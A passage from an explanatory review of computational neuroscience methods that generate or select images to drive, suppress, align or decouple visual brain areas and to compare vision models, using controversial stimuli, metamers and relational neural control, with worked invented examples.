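| 2 | 78–223 | 252 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 27–164 | 152 | 3.5 |

The first two sites ended up above their normal range on average, and the third near the top of it. Each site's response rose strongly only when that site was the target, and changes at the other sites were typically close to zero. The team had picked these seven sites partly because their responses were not strongly correlated, which makes them easier to control separately.

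Control was less precise when the team targeted combinations of sites. Across four experiments in three monkeys, the typical DM was 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the DOM. But the DOM is an average over all the unwanted directions. With ten sites there are nine such directions, so the total unwanted movement was the DOM multiplied by √9, or about 3.2 standard deviations, slightly more than the intended movement. The unwanted movement varied from photograph to photograph, so much of it cancelled out when the team averaged the movements over all the photographs before measuring it, and the ratio of DM to DOM rose to nearly five.

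In three of these four experiments, the team also used the model to choose the directions, taking the eight with the strongest predicted control and only the two with the weakest, so a random selection might have given a lower average. The model ranked the directions fairly well, but it generally predicted stronger and more precise control than the monkeys' neurons showed.

Some of the side effects may be impossible to avoid. When Gaziv and colleagues set the budget to zero, the program found no changes that moved the target, even in the model. They attribute this partly to correlations between sites. They also tested how much the fitting step contributes by using units from the model itself in place of a monkey. Even with over a million training images, as many as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended to unwanted movement was five times lower than predicted. Differences between the network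 and the brain can't explain this gap, because the test used only the model.

These images are less useful for finding out what a site responds to. The changes were nearly invisible to the naked eye, and they differed for every photograph and every target. When the team required the program to add the same pattern to every photograph, the model predicted almost no effect. Someone comparing the original and changed versions would therefore struggle to name a feature that the target site responds to, even where the control worked very well. Preliminary tests also suggested that lowering a site's activity is harder than raising it, so the team concentrated on increases, which leaves half of the problem of decoupling two components open.

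### Searching for one human brain area at a time

In people, researchers generally use fMRI and study whole areas instead of single sites. They usually test areas that respond most to one category of image, such as the fusiform face area (FFA) for faces, the parahippocampal place area (PPA) for places, and the extrastriate body area (EBA) for bodies.

In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) searched for exceptions to these preferences. They scanned four people viewing 185 images, fitted models to the average response of each area, and ran about 3.5 million photographs through the models. For each area, the 5,000 photographs with the highest predicted responses all belonged to the expected category, as did images synthesised with BigGAN. The team would have scanned people viewing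 any exceptions, but found none, so the predicted responses to the top images remain untested.

As a control, the team selected AlexNet units that preferred faces in the kind of test used to define the FFA. They repeated the search on these units and found that 85% of the top images were not faces, so the original outcome was not guaranteed.

Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, tested such images in the scanner. Their program, NeuroGen, combines a version of BigGAN with an encoding model, which they built from the Natural Scenes Dataset. They then scanned six new people. Images predicted to produce the maximum response in an area produced more activity there than images predicted to produce an average response. But the synthetic images produced no more activity than the best photographs in the FFA or the EBA,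 and they produced less in an area that responds to written words.

The synthetic images were also not very specific, since those made for one part of the FFA raised responses in the other face areas too. This is expected when a search scores a single area, because features that excite one face area usually excite the others. In a second session, the team tailored images to each person. The targeted part of the FFA responded somewhat more to a person's own synthetic images than to those made for other participants, but the difference was not significant.

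### Separating two face areas

A more recent scanner experiment did separate two face areas, using BrainDiVE, a program Luo and colleagues introduced in 2023. BrainDiVE generates images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. It uses the gradient of an encoding model to steer this process towards images that should activate a chosen area. Henderson and colleagues described the experiment in a talk whose abstract appears in the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* (2026).

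They generated images for several areas and showed them to 12 new participants. The images activated the intended areas and brought out their category preferences more strongly than natural images did. The team also activated the FFA and the occipital face area to different degrees. They interpret this as further evidence that the two areas encode different aspects of faces.

This is stronger evidence of decoupling than showing that a face drives the FFA and a building drives the PPA, since both areas here respond to faces. Henderson and colleagues don't describe in the abstract how the images for the two areas differed or how large the difference in activity was. The result supports the claim that the two areas can be driven separately, but without those details we can't tell which aspects of a face drive each one.

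### Adding and subtracting whole areas

*NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, first posted in December 2025) applied the search directly to pairs of human brain areas. Several members of the team had worked on NeuroGen. Their program represents an image as 16 vectors, 12,288 numbers in all, taken from a network trained on pictures and text. An encoding model predicts the brain's response from these numbers, and gradient steps change them to improve the score. A diffusion model turns the result into a picture.

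The team describe their scores for two areas as adding or subtracting the areas' average responses. The full formulas contain a further term that keeps the two responses in balance. If m₁ and m₂ are the average predicted responses of the two areas, the program maximises

- 0.5 × (m₁ + m₂) − 0.5 × |m₁ − m₂| to drive both areas
- 0.5 × (m₁ − m₂) − 0.5 × |m₁ + m₂| to drive the first and suppress the second

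With both weights set to 0.5, as in all of the experiments, the first formula equals the smaller of m₁ and m₂, and the second equals the smaller of m₁ and −m₂. Suppose one image gives responses of 3 and 0, where zero is roughly an average response, and another gives 1 and −1. Under plain subtraction, the first image scores higher, by 3 to 2. Under NeuroVolve's score, the second image scores higher, by 1 to 0, because only that image pushes the second area below average. A search with plain subtraction can therefore succeed by strongly exciting one area and leaving the other near average, while a search with NeuroVolve's score cannot.

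Chen and colleagues paired the FFA with V1 and with the PPA, then searched for images that drive both areas in a pair and images that drive either one while suppressing the other. Starting from a picture of a cat, the search for images that drive both the FFA and the PPA produced human faces with buildings or other surroundings. From the same picture, driving the FFA and suppressing the PPA produced faces on a plain background. Driving both V1 and the FFA produced crowds of faces with fine, colourful detail, while driving the FFA and suppressing V1 produced fewer faces, flatter textures and less colour.

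These pictures match what neuroscientists already knew about the three areas, which is reassuring about the method but means the pictures add little new knowledge. The results were more varied when the team searched only for a low response in one area. The team notes that there may be many more ways to leave an area inactive than to excite it.

### Checking images with a second model

Chen and colleagues checked these two-area images with a second encoding model that had played no part in the search, but did not show them to anyone in a scanner. The second model used features from a different network, CLIP, and worked from the finished picture, whereas the first model had only handled the 16 vectors. In the examples they plot, the second model also predicted that the responses would move in the intended directions. One search was for high responses in V1 and the FFA, and the other was for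 a high response in the PPA and a low one in the FFA.

This check can catch some images that get a high predicted response only because of a quirk in the model guiding the search, since a model built on different features is less likely to have the same quirk. It also confirms that the predicted effect remains after the vectors are turned into a picture.

But the two models could make the same mistakes, because both learned from scans of the same people looking at mostly the same photographs. If close-up faces usually had blurred backgrounds, for example, both models might learn to link a blurred background with activity in the FFA, and both would then be wrong about an image with a blurred background and no face. Agreement between the models is evidence that the prediction doesn't depend on one network's features, but only a new measurement can show how the brain responds.

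The team ran a scanner test on a different target, the amygdala, a deep brain structure involved in emotion. They prepared five sets of 65 images. Three sets were photographs chosen from 72,000 for their high, low or near-zero predicted responses. For the other two, NeuroVolve altered the near-zero photographs to raise or lower the predicted response. The images generated for a high response mostly showed faces with strong expressions, and those for a low response showed buildings and vehicles. Besides using the second model as a check, the team used it in this experiment to choose the photographs and to decide which generated images to keep.

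Six new people viewed all 325 images twice. The generated "high" images produced more activity in the amygdala than the near-zero photographs they came from. The generated "low" images produced somewhat less, but the difference was not significant. Generated images did not raise or lower activity more than the best photographs did. Chen and colleagues averaged the responses across people before testing for differences between images, so the result generalises more safely to similar images than to other people.

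Generated images and photographs that had the same effect on the amygdala had different effects on some other brain regions. Of 378 regions, 78 responded differently to generated and natural "high" images, and 84 responded differently to generated and natural "low" images. V4 was among the areas that responded more to the generated images in both cases, which the team suggest may be because of the images' bright colours and textures.

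## Images on which whole models disagree or agree, from 2008

When the NeuroVolve team checked their images with a second encoding model, they were looking for agreement. Researchers who want to choose between two models look for disagreement instead, because an image on which both models give the same answer can't help them choose. This line of work is slightly older than activation maximisation. It compares complete models of the same thing, such as how people recognise objects, so where two models conflict, at least one of them is wrong. (Two brain areas, by contrast, can respond differently to an image without either being wrong.)

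### Holding one model fixed

Researchers usually compare two models by collecting people's judgements of many images and checking which model predicts them better. Wang and Simoncelli (2008) objected in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* that no such collection comes close to covering the range of possible images. Even if each pixel could only be light or dark, there would be 2ᴺ possible images of N pixels.

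They had a computer choose the images instead. Starting from one image, the program changes it to make the second model's output as high as possible, and then as low as possible, while keeping the first model's output fixed. People compare the two resulting images. If they see a clear difference in the quantity being modelled, the first model is wrong, because it gives both images the same output. The program then repeats the search with the models' roles reversed.

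A simple case is the perceived contrast of a bright square on a darker background. One model of contrast takes the difference in brightness between the two, and another divides that difference by the background's brightness. The table uses invented values for a screen whose brightness runs from 10 to 100.

| Image | Background | Square | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting image | 20 | 40 | 20 | 1 |
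| Difference fixed, highest ratio | 10 | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| Difference fixed, lowest ratio | 80 | 100 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Ratio fixed, highest difference | 50 | 100 | 50 | 1 |
| Ratio fixed, lowest difference | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1 |

If people see much more contrast in the second image than in the third, the difference model is wrong. If the last two images seem to have equal contrast, the result doesn't rule out the ratio model.

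Wang and Simoncelli then tested two formulas for the quality of a distorted photograph. Mean squared error averages the squared pixel differences from the original, and the structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local structure. From ten photographs at ten levels of noise, the program made 200 pairs of images, half with equal error and half with equal SSIM. Five people, one of them an author, picked the better image in each pair. They were guessing at low noise. At higher noise, they could easily tell apart the images with equal error but disagreed about those with equal SSIM.

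SSIM therefore did better, although some images with equal SSIM also differed visibly in quality. The method can reject a model but can't establish that the other one is right. People may also see no difference because the search stopped before reaching the most extreme images.

### Pushing two models in opposite directions

Maximum differentiation suits models that give one number per image. Classifiers give a probability for every category, and Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, adapted the idea to them. A controversial stimulus is an input on which two or more models give clearly different outputs. To find an image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3, their program looks for a high value of

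c(x) = min { p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

where p_A(7) is the probability that model A gives to the image containing a 7. Suppose A gives 0.95 to a 7 and 0.02 to a 3, while B gives 0.60 to a 3 and 0.10 to a 7. The four terms are 0.95, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.90, so the score is 0.60. Making A more confident would not raise it, and the search has to work on B. NeuroVolve's score for two brain areas also takes the smaller of two values, for the same reason. In practice the program starts from noise and follows the gradient of a smoothed version of this score.

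The method resembles a search for adversarial examples, which are images that fool a classifier, usually after a change too small for people to notice. A researcher needs the correct label to know that the classifier is wrong. Researchers usually assume that a small change leaves the label the same, but a large change might really turn a 7 into a 3. The search for a controversial image doesn't need a label. If model A classifies an image as a 7 and not a 3, and model B classifies it as a 3 and not a 7, at least one of them must be wrong.

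The search can't identify which model is wrong, and both may be wrong if the image looks like a 5 or like nothing at all. Finding out requires comparing the models with something else. Golan and colleagues used people, and other researchers have since used neurons in inferotemporal cortex, as described later.

They needed unusual images because accurate classifiers mostly agree on ordinary ones, even when those classifiers rely on different features. In their example, owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could then tell pets from wild animals by camera artefacts, which people don't use, and still score well on a standard test.

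Their first experiment compared nine models of handwritten digits. The team showed 30 people 720 controversial images, 20 for each of the 36 pairs of models, along with 100 ordinary digits. Participants rated how likely each image was to contain each of the ten digits, and could choose several digits or none. The team correlated each model's probabilities with each person's ratings.

Images made from two ordinary classifiers often looked meaningless to people, which was evidence against both models. The best predictions came from a generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like and classifies a new image by how well it fits each digit.

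A second experiment used seven models of small colour photographs in ten categories, with 60 people in two groups. Each group saw 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones. The best model overall was a hybrid, trained both to classify photographs and to learn what photographs in general look like. No model in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings.

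The ranking also depended on the mix of images. On the controversial images alone, the hybrid was not significantly better than two networks trained to resist small deliberate changes. On the ordinary photographs alone, a standard classifier did best. Controversial images expose differences between models well, but a model's score on them does not measure how well it predicts people in general.

### Robust classifiers against people

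Robust networks, which are trained to resist small deliberate changes to images, looked relatively human-like in these experiments. But when Golan and colleagues searched for images on which two robust networks disagreed, people often could not recognise the results. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues kept the images object-like by searching with BigGAN. They used CMA-ES, the evolutionary algorithm from some of the monkey experiments, to adjust 128 latent numbers and two more that set the blend of two categories, such as "lion" and "race car".

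They compared four robust classifiers using 1,008 images, each designed to make two of them disagree. Sixty people chose between the two categories, with ten people judging each image. Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images made to target it. In comparison, the majority choice of the other nine viewers predicted each person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

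Part of that result follows from the design. The two target classifiers always favour opposite categories, so each answer matches exactly one of them, and the four scores had to average about 50%. But they did not all have to be near 50%. If one classifier's category boundaries had matched people's, it would have scored far higher and its rivals lower. In simulations of that case, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

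The team also tested classifiers on images that had been made without using those classifiers. On these images, the original four agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time, and 17 other robust classifiers averaged 67.3%. Two people judging the same image agreed 81.3% of the time. Much of the failure was therefore specific to the classifier the search had targeted, but some was common to all of them. The images in both tests were chosen to divide classifiers, so neither set of figures estimates how often these networks and people disagree about ordinary photographs.

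### Disagreement about similarity

Two models can also disagree about which images resemble each other. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (Golan, Guo and colleagues, 2022) extended the search from single classifications to these patterns of similarity. It compared six networks that had the same architecture (VGG-16) but different training. One learned to classify objects, two to identify faces and two to reconstruct face images. The sixth learned inverse rendering, which means recovering the settings that a 3D graphics program used to draw a face.

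Their program adjusts a whole set of face pairs at once. It treats each network in turn as if it were the true model of human judgement and calculates

d = (how well a separately trained copy predicts its dissimilarities) − (how well the best rival does)

The search then maximises the average of −exp(−10d) over the six networks. If d is −0.1, a rival beats the copy and the term is −2.72. At 0.1 the term is −0.37, and at 0.3 it is −0.05. Rescuing a network that the current faces confuse with a rival is therefore worth much more than widening a gap that already exists. (The full version also allows for not knowing which layer of each network corresponds best to human judgement.)

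Ninety people arranged pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked, six pairs at a time. One group of 30 saw random faces, another saw pairs chosen to cover a wide range of differences, and the third saw the controversial set. No network beat all the others on the first two sets. On the controversial set, the inverse-rendering network predicted people's judgements significantly better than each of the other five, and the team got the same result with a second controversial set.

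The inverse-rendering network had an advantage because the team made the test faces with the same graphics model used to train it. In a follow-up, *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) tested 864 people on three kinds of faces. The inverse-rendering network was again among the best for faces from the graphics model, seen from the front or from varied angles. For photorealistic faces from another generator, a network trained to identify people in real photographs did best. Across all conditions, these two networks and the object-sorting network were statistically tied. Testing with a single generator can therefore favour the wrong model, much as searching with only one can give a misleading picture of a neuron.

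### Images that leave a response unchanged

Models can also be compared by which changes to an image leave their responses the same. A response is invariant to a change that does not affect it. A metamer is an image that differs from a target image but produces almost the same response in a model. The term comes from colour vision, where two physically different mixtures of light can look identical.

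Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers by starting from noise and changing it until the activity it produced in one layer of a network matched the activity produced by a photograph. They asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. People recognised metamers from early layers, which look much like the original photographs. Their accuracy was near chance for metamers from the last layers of ten standard networks, although the networks still classified these images correctly.

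Other networks often failed to recognise these late-layer metamers too. Across many networks and layers, the more often other networks recognised a metamer, the more often people did. This suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network and not needed for the task. However, the test can only provide evidence against a model. A model that output every image unchanged would explain nothing about vision, but it would pass because each image's only metamer would be the image itself.

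Boehm, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, searched for metamers for several networks at once, switching between networks every few steps, and obtained more recognisable images. If each network has its own blind spots, a metamer for several networks should avoid most of them, because it keeps the features to which at least some of the networks respond.

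### Why invariances can be shared in one direction only

Suppose model A responds to an object's shape and colour, and model B only to its shape. Any change that leaves A's response the same also leaves B's the same, but a change of colour alters only A's. A's metamers therefore transfer to B, while B's may not transfer to A. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) gives the extreme case of a model that produces the same output for every image. This model has every invariance that any other model has, but hardly any other model has all of this model's invariances.

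Measures such as RSA compare two networks' responses to the same images and give one number for the pair, so they can't capture this. Nanda and colleagues instead made metamers with one network and measured how similar the second network's responses to the originals and the metamers were. A score of 1 means full agreement. They also made worst-case metamers, chosen to leave the first network's responses unchanged while changing the second's as much as possible. The table gives their results for small networks trained on the ten-category photographs, with an ordinary similarity measure for comparison.

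| Made with → tested on | Similarity on photographs | Metamers | Worst-case metamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary → ordinary | 0.967 | 0.562, 0.605 | 0.064, 0.085 |
| Robust → robust | 0.937 | 0.934, 0.939 | 0.078, 0.096 |
| Robust → ordinary | 0.536 | 0.509 | 0.070 |
| Ordinary → robust | 0.536 | 0.405 | 0.054 |

(The first two rows have two scores each because either network in the pair can make the metamers.)

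The two ordinary networks differed only in their random starting weights, and their responses to photographs were nearly interchangeable, but their metamers transferred only moderately well. The two robust networks shared far more of their invariances, yet a search for images that separate them brought their score below 0.1 as well. Finding an image that separates two components is weak evidence that they differ much in general, because an optimiser may find such images even for components that agree on nearly everything else.

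### Fifteen families of brain models

In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (November 2026), Ono, Yamashita and colleagues applied the same test to encoding models of the human brain. They used 80 image classifiers from 15 families of architecture, such as VGG, ResNet and MobileNet. For each classifier, they fitted one model of visual area V1 and one of V4 for each of the eight participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset, giving 1,280 encoding models. Each model reduces the classifier's features to 256 numbers and predicts each voxel's response from a weighted sum of them.

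The team made one metamer per family for each of 600 combinations of participant, area and target photograph, or 9,000 in all. The program started from noise and changed the pixels over 800 steps so that every model in the family predicted nearly the same response to the metamer as to the photograph. The team then tested each metamer on the models of all 15 families.

Their transfer score is the negative of the squared change in predicted response, divided by the average squared difference between the responses to two unrelated photographs. A score of 0 means no change, and −1 means that the responses to the metamer and its target differ as much as those to two unrelated photographs. The mean was −0.087 when the same model family made and tested the metamer, and −0.413 when the families differed. Models fitted to the same brain responses can therefore be insensitive to quite different changes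 to an image.

Some gap was to be expected, since the program made each metamer to satisfy its own family. The pattern between families is more informative. Ono and colleagues arranged the scores in a matrix T, with a row for each family that made metamers and a column for each family that tested them. They then split T into two parts:

S = (T + Tᵀ) / 2 and A = (T − Tᵀ) / 2

where Tᵀ is T with its rows and columns swapped. The symmetric part S is the average of the two directions, and the antisymmetric part A is half the difference between them. Here is an invented example with two families, P and Q.

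| Made with → tested on | T | S | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| P → P | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| P → Q | −0.30 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Q → P | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| Q → Q | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

S and A sum to T. The two families' metamers transfer with an average score of −0.40, and P's metamers transfer better to Q than Q's do to P. Two families are too few to tell whether P's metamers transfer well to models in general or only to Q.

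For each of 15 families, the team estimated how well its metamers transferred overall and how well its own responses held up under other families' metamers. These general tendencies accounted for about 83% of the variation in the symmetric part and 91% of that in the antisymmetric part. The remaining variation was specific to particular pairs of families. It was small but repeatable, and including it reduced the error in predicting scores for new target photographs by 6.4%.

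Average transfer can hide a difference in direction. For V4 in one participant, VGG and MobileNet had almost the same overall transfer, but VGG's metamers worked well on other families, while VGG's own responses changed a lot under other families' metamers. MobileNet had the opposite pattern. Based on these tendencies alone, a VGG metamer tested on MobileNet should score about 0.35 higher than a MobileNet metamer tested on VGG.

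Invariances may not be the only cause of the difference. The families contained between one and 15 classifiers, and a metamer that must match eight VGG models is more tightly constrained than one that must match three MobileNet models. Some families may also be harder to match in 800 steps.

The pattern also reveals little about the brain so far. The scores were similar when the team tested the same metamers on models of other participants, with a mean correlation of 0.872, but every participant's model used the same classifiers. The pattern was even more consistent across participants when the team compared classifier features directly, without the weights fitted to brain data. Those weights did contribute some of the pattern, because part of it remained after the team adjusted for the features, and that part disappeared when they used random weights.

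All 9,000 metamers started from noise, and many may lie far from the photographs used to fit the models. Ono and colleagues did not show the metamers to anyone. When a VGG metamer leaves VGG's predictions unchanged but shifts MobileNet's, the two models disagree about V4. Scanning someone while they look at the metamer and its target could test which model's prediction is closer.

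## How relational neural control works, 2024 to 2025

Relational neural control also uses encoding models of V1 and V4, but it compares the two areas with each other instead of comparing rival models of one area. Gifford and Cichy (May 2024), in *Disentangling the unique contribution of human retinotopic regions using neural control*, searched more than 100,000 photographs for ones that separate pairs of areas from V1 to V4. Gifford, Jastrzebowska and colleagues (August 2024), in *Relational Neural Control*, named the method and added the search for images that align two areas. The version that Gifford and colleagues published in June 2025 adds an image generator and four more areas: the FFA, EBA and PPA, which respond most strongly to faces, bodies and places respectively, and the retrosplenial cortex (RSC), which plays a part in navigation.

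The published method consists of three searches:

| Search | Response | Output | Source of images | Pairs of areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Univariate | Average over voxels | 25 photographs per condition | 73,000 photographs | All 28 |
| Multivariate | Pattern across voxels | A set of 50 photographs per condition | 73,000 photographs | All 28 |
| Generative | Average over voxels | One synthetic image per run | DeePSiM | V1 and V4 only |

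The team used the generator for only one pair of areas, V1 and V4, and only for their average responses, so most of the results come from selecting photographs.

### Sixty-four encoding models

The team used 64 encoding models, one for each of eight brain areas in each of eight people. Each model predicts the responses of all the voxels in its area. The voxels share a convolutional network called GNet, and each has its own readout. GNet starts with random weights and learns all of them from the brain scans, whereas many encoding models borrow their network from an image classifier, as Bashivan and colleagues did with AlexNet.

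Before training, the team rescaled each voxel's responses within each scanning session to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A predicted response of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the voxel's average. They trained the models on single scanner readings, not on averages of repeats. They made 75 passes through the readings in batches of 128, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. They used each voxel's error to adjust that voxel's readout, and the combined error of all the voxels to adjust GNet. They kept the weights from the pass with the lowest error on 485 other photographs.

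Each of the 64 models started from different random weights. A network's final errors depend partly on its starting weights. If the V1 and V4 models had started from the same weights and both overestimated the response to striped shirts, a search for photographs that drive both areas would rank striped shirts highly, even if neither area responds to them much. Models of different people could share errors in the same way, and a result would then seem to hold for a new person only because that person's model had the same error.

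Separate starting weights make such coincidences less likely but don't rule them out. All 64 models have the same architecture, and the V1 and V4 models for any one person were trained on data from the same photographs and scanning sessions.

The models were less accurate for areas further along the visual hierarchy. The table gives the share of explainable variance the models captured, averaged over the eight people, and the number of voxels the team kept. As before, the team kept only voxels whose signal had a standard deviation more than half that of the noise.

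| Area | Photographs | Artificial images | Voxels kept, all eight people | Fewest voxels kept in one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 78% | 61% | 3,824 of 9,039 | 234 |
| V2 | 73% | 52% | 2,861 of 8,792 | 168 |
| V3 | 65% | 47% | 1,845 of 7,761 | 68 |
| V4 | 53% | 39% | 828 of 3,982 | 40 |

An area's average response is therefore the average of its more reliable voxels, which may be a small part of the area. Gifford and colleagues kept about a fifth of the voxels in V4. In the RSC they kept about a tenth, and only 13 of 799 in one person, according to their supplement.

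The team also tested whether the models' predictions were less noisy than real scans. They predicted a single scanner reading from another reading of the same image, from the average of two other readings, and from the model. The model's predictions explained the most variance, a significant difference in all eight people. Since nobody in the dataset saw a photograph more than three times, a search using the models draws on less noisy responses than a search through the original recordings would.

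The team released the trained models in a toolkit called the Brain Encoding Response Generator (BERG), so anyone rebuilding the method can skip the training. Users can get predicted responses to any image with a few lines of code. Gifford and colleagues caution that the models miss some of the predictable signal and generalise imperfectly to unfamiliar kinds of image. A Vision Sciences Society abstract from May 2026 describes a growing library that covers several recording methods and more than one species.

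### Selecting photographs by average response

For the univariate search, a program runs all 73,000 photographs through the models of two areas and averages each area's predictions over voxels and people, which gives each photograph one number per area. The program needs to compute an area's numbers only once and can reuse them for every pair that includes that area.

Each area also needs a baseline, so that "driven" and "suppressed" have a fixed meaning. The program drew 25 photographs at random, calculated the area's average response to them, and repeated this a million times. It then chose the set of 25 whose average was closest to the mean of all the draws, and used that set's average as the baseline.

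To align two areas, the program adds their responses to each photograph and sorts the photographs by the sum. Those with the highest sums drive both areas, and those with the lowest suppress both. To decouple the areas, the program subtracts the second area's response from the first's and sorts by the difference. Photographs with the highest differences drive the first area and suppress the second, and those with the lowest do the reverse. For each of these four conditions, the program keeps the 25 most extreme photographs for which both responses differ from their baselines by at least 0.04 in the intended direction.

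Here is the procedure on five invented photographs, with both baselines at 0 and one photograph to select per condition.

| Photograph | V1 | V4 | V1 + V4 | V1 − V4 | Selected to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate of food | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.10 | Drive both |
| Empty sky | −0.70 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.20 | Suppress both |
| Hedge | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Drive V1, suppress V4 |
| Plane | −0.25 | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.40 | Drive V4, suppress V1 |
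| Gravel | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.63 | Nothing |

The gravel image has the largest difference, but it keeps V4's response slightly above baseline, so it can't count as suppressing V4. The program selects the hedge image instead.

The margin is only 0.04 standard deviations of a voxel's readings, so it ensures that both areas move in the right direction but not that both move far. Photographs that meet it are still ranked by the plain sum or difference. A photograph that gives V1 a response of 0.90 and V4 a response of −0.05 would rank above one that gives 0.40 and −0.40, because the difference is 0.95 for the first and 0.80 for the second.

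### Generating simple images for V1 and V4

A photograph that drives V4 and suppresses V1 might contain a plane, a vapour trail and some cloud, though only one of these may contribute to the effect. Gifford and colleagues designed the generative search to remove the irrelevant content by looking for the simplest image that puts V1 and V4 into the chosen state.

The program first draws 1,000 latent vectors of 4,096 numbers each from a standard normal distribution. DeePSiM turns each vector into an image, and the encoding models predict the responses of V1 and V4, averaged over voxels and all eight people. The program saves each image as a PNG and uses the file size as the measure of complexity.

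PNG compression is lossless, so the file must hold enough information to restore every pixel exactly. Flat colour and regular repetition take up much less space than irregular detail. A plain white image of 256 by 256 pixels fits in less than a kilobyte, while an image of random coloured dots at the same size needs nearly 200 kilobytes.

The search has two goals, in a fixed order. Both areas must first reach a threshold 0.6 above or below their baselines, depending on the condition. This is 15 times the margin for photographs. Once an image reaches both thresholds, only its file size counts. The program combines the two goals in a single score *g*, where lower is better:

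- *g* = *F* if both areas reach their thresholds
- *g* = 10¹⁰ − *m* if either area does not

Here *F* is the file size, *m* is the sum or difference of the two responses, signed so that larger values are better, and 10¹⁰ is a penalty. In an invented example, the aim is to drive both areas, and both thresholds are 0.6.

| Image | V1 | V4 | File size in bytes | Score *g* | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
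| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 40,000 | 10¹⁰ − 0.90 | 4 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.55 | 150,000 | 10¹⁰ − 1.50 | 3 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.70 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 2 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.62 | 70,000 | 70,000 | 1 |

Image A has the smallest file but ranks last, because file size counts only after both areas reach their thresholds. Image B has the same total response as image C, but its V4 response is below the threshold. Image D ranks first, although it drives both areas less than image C does.

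No image in the search produces a file anywhere near ten billion bytes, so any image that reaches both thresholds ranks above any that doesn't. The penalty is also the same for every image that falls short, which means that these images still rank by their responses and the search can keep improving them. The more obvious approach would be to add response and simplicity together with some weighting. An image could then make up for a weak response by being very plain, and a blank image might win. (Anyone rebuilding the method should store the scores as 64-bit numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring values near ten billion are 1,024 apart, so images A and B would get the same score.)

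To make the next generation, the program keeps the 250 best latent vectors unchanged and creates 750 new ones, each from two parents. Three quarters of a new vector comes from the better parent and a quarter from the other. Each of the new vector's 4,096 numbers then has a one in four chance of a random change, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.75. After 500 generations, or about 375,000 different images, the program returns the best image from the final generation.

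The program chooses parents at random, with better vectors more likely to be chosen. It converts the scores to standard deviations from their mean, multiplies them by 0.5 and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function. Because of the penalty, if only one image out of 1,000 reaches both thresholds, its score is about 32 standard deviations better than the average. The softmax then gives it practically all of the probability, and it becomes a parent of nearly every vector in the next generation. The rest of the run could stay close to that first successful image, so a single run would be weak evidence that the features in its final image are the best ones. The team ran the search ten times for each condition from different random starts, and the ten final images looked very similar.

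Some conditions left much more time for simplification than others. In the run that Gifford and colleagues show in detail, images first reached both thresholds at these points:

| Condition | Generation | Generations left |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress both | 32 | 468 |
| Drive both | 35 | 465 |
| Drive V4, suppress V1 | 76 | 424 |
| Drive V1, suppress V4 | 372 | 128 |

The final images for driving V1 and suppressing V4 may therefore contain more unnecessary detail than the others.

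File size is also an imperfect measure of how many visual features an image contains. A regular grid and an irregular scatter of fine lines might drive V1 equally well, but the grid makes a smaller file, so the search would favor it. Some of the regularity in the final images could therefore come from the file-size criterion rather than V1. To check, the team repeated the search without the second goal. The images were more complex but contained the same main features.

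A genetic algorithm suits the second goal, because file size changes in jumps that give no useful gradient.

### Searching for sets of 50 photographs

An RSA score belongs to a whole set of photographs, so the multivariate search can't rank them one at a time. There are more than 10¹⁷⁸ possible sets, and the program can try only a few million. It works as follows:

1. Draw 2,400 random sets of 50 photographs, with no photograph repeated within a set.
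2. For each set, compute both areas' similarity matrices from the predicted responses, average each area's matrices over people, and correlate the two averages across the 1,225 pairs of photographs.
3. Keep the 200 best sets. For alignment these have the highest correlations, and for decoupling they have the correlations closest to zero.
4. Make five altered copies of each set by replacing 1, 5, 12, 25 or 38 of its photographs with random ones from the library.
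5. Add 1,200 new random sets, which brings the total back to 2,400, and return to step 2.

After 2,000 generations, the program returns the best set. Unlike the generative search, it never combines two parents.

The altered copies range from small adjustments to almost complete replacements. Changing one photograph affects only 49 of the 1,225 pairs, so the score usually changes little and the program can fine-tune a good set. Changing 38 leaves only 66 pairs unchanged. Together with the new random sets, these large changes help the search find better sets when small changes no longer improve the score. The program also keeps the 200 best sets unchanged, so the best score in the population can never get worse.

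The invented example in the next table shows why the target for decoupling is zero and not −1. It gives similarities for four photographs in V1 and two possible sets of similarities for V4.

| Pair of photographs | V1 | V4 if reversed | V4 if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
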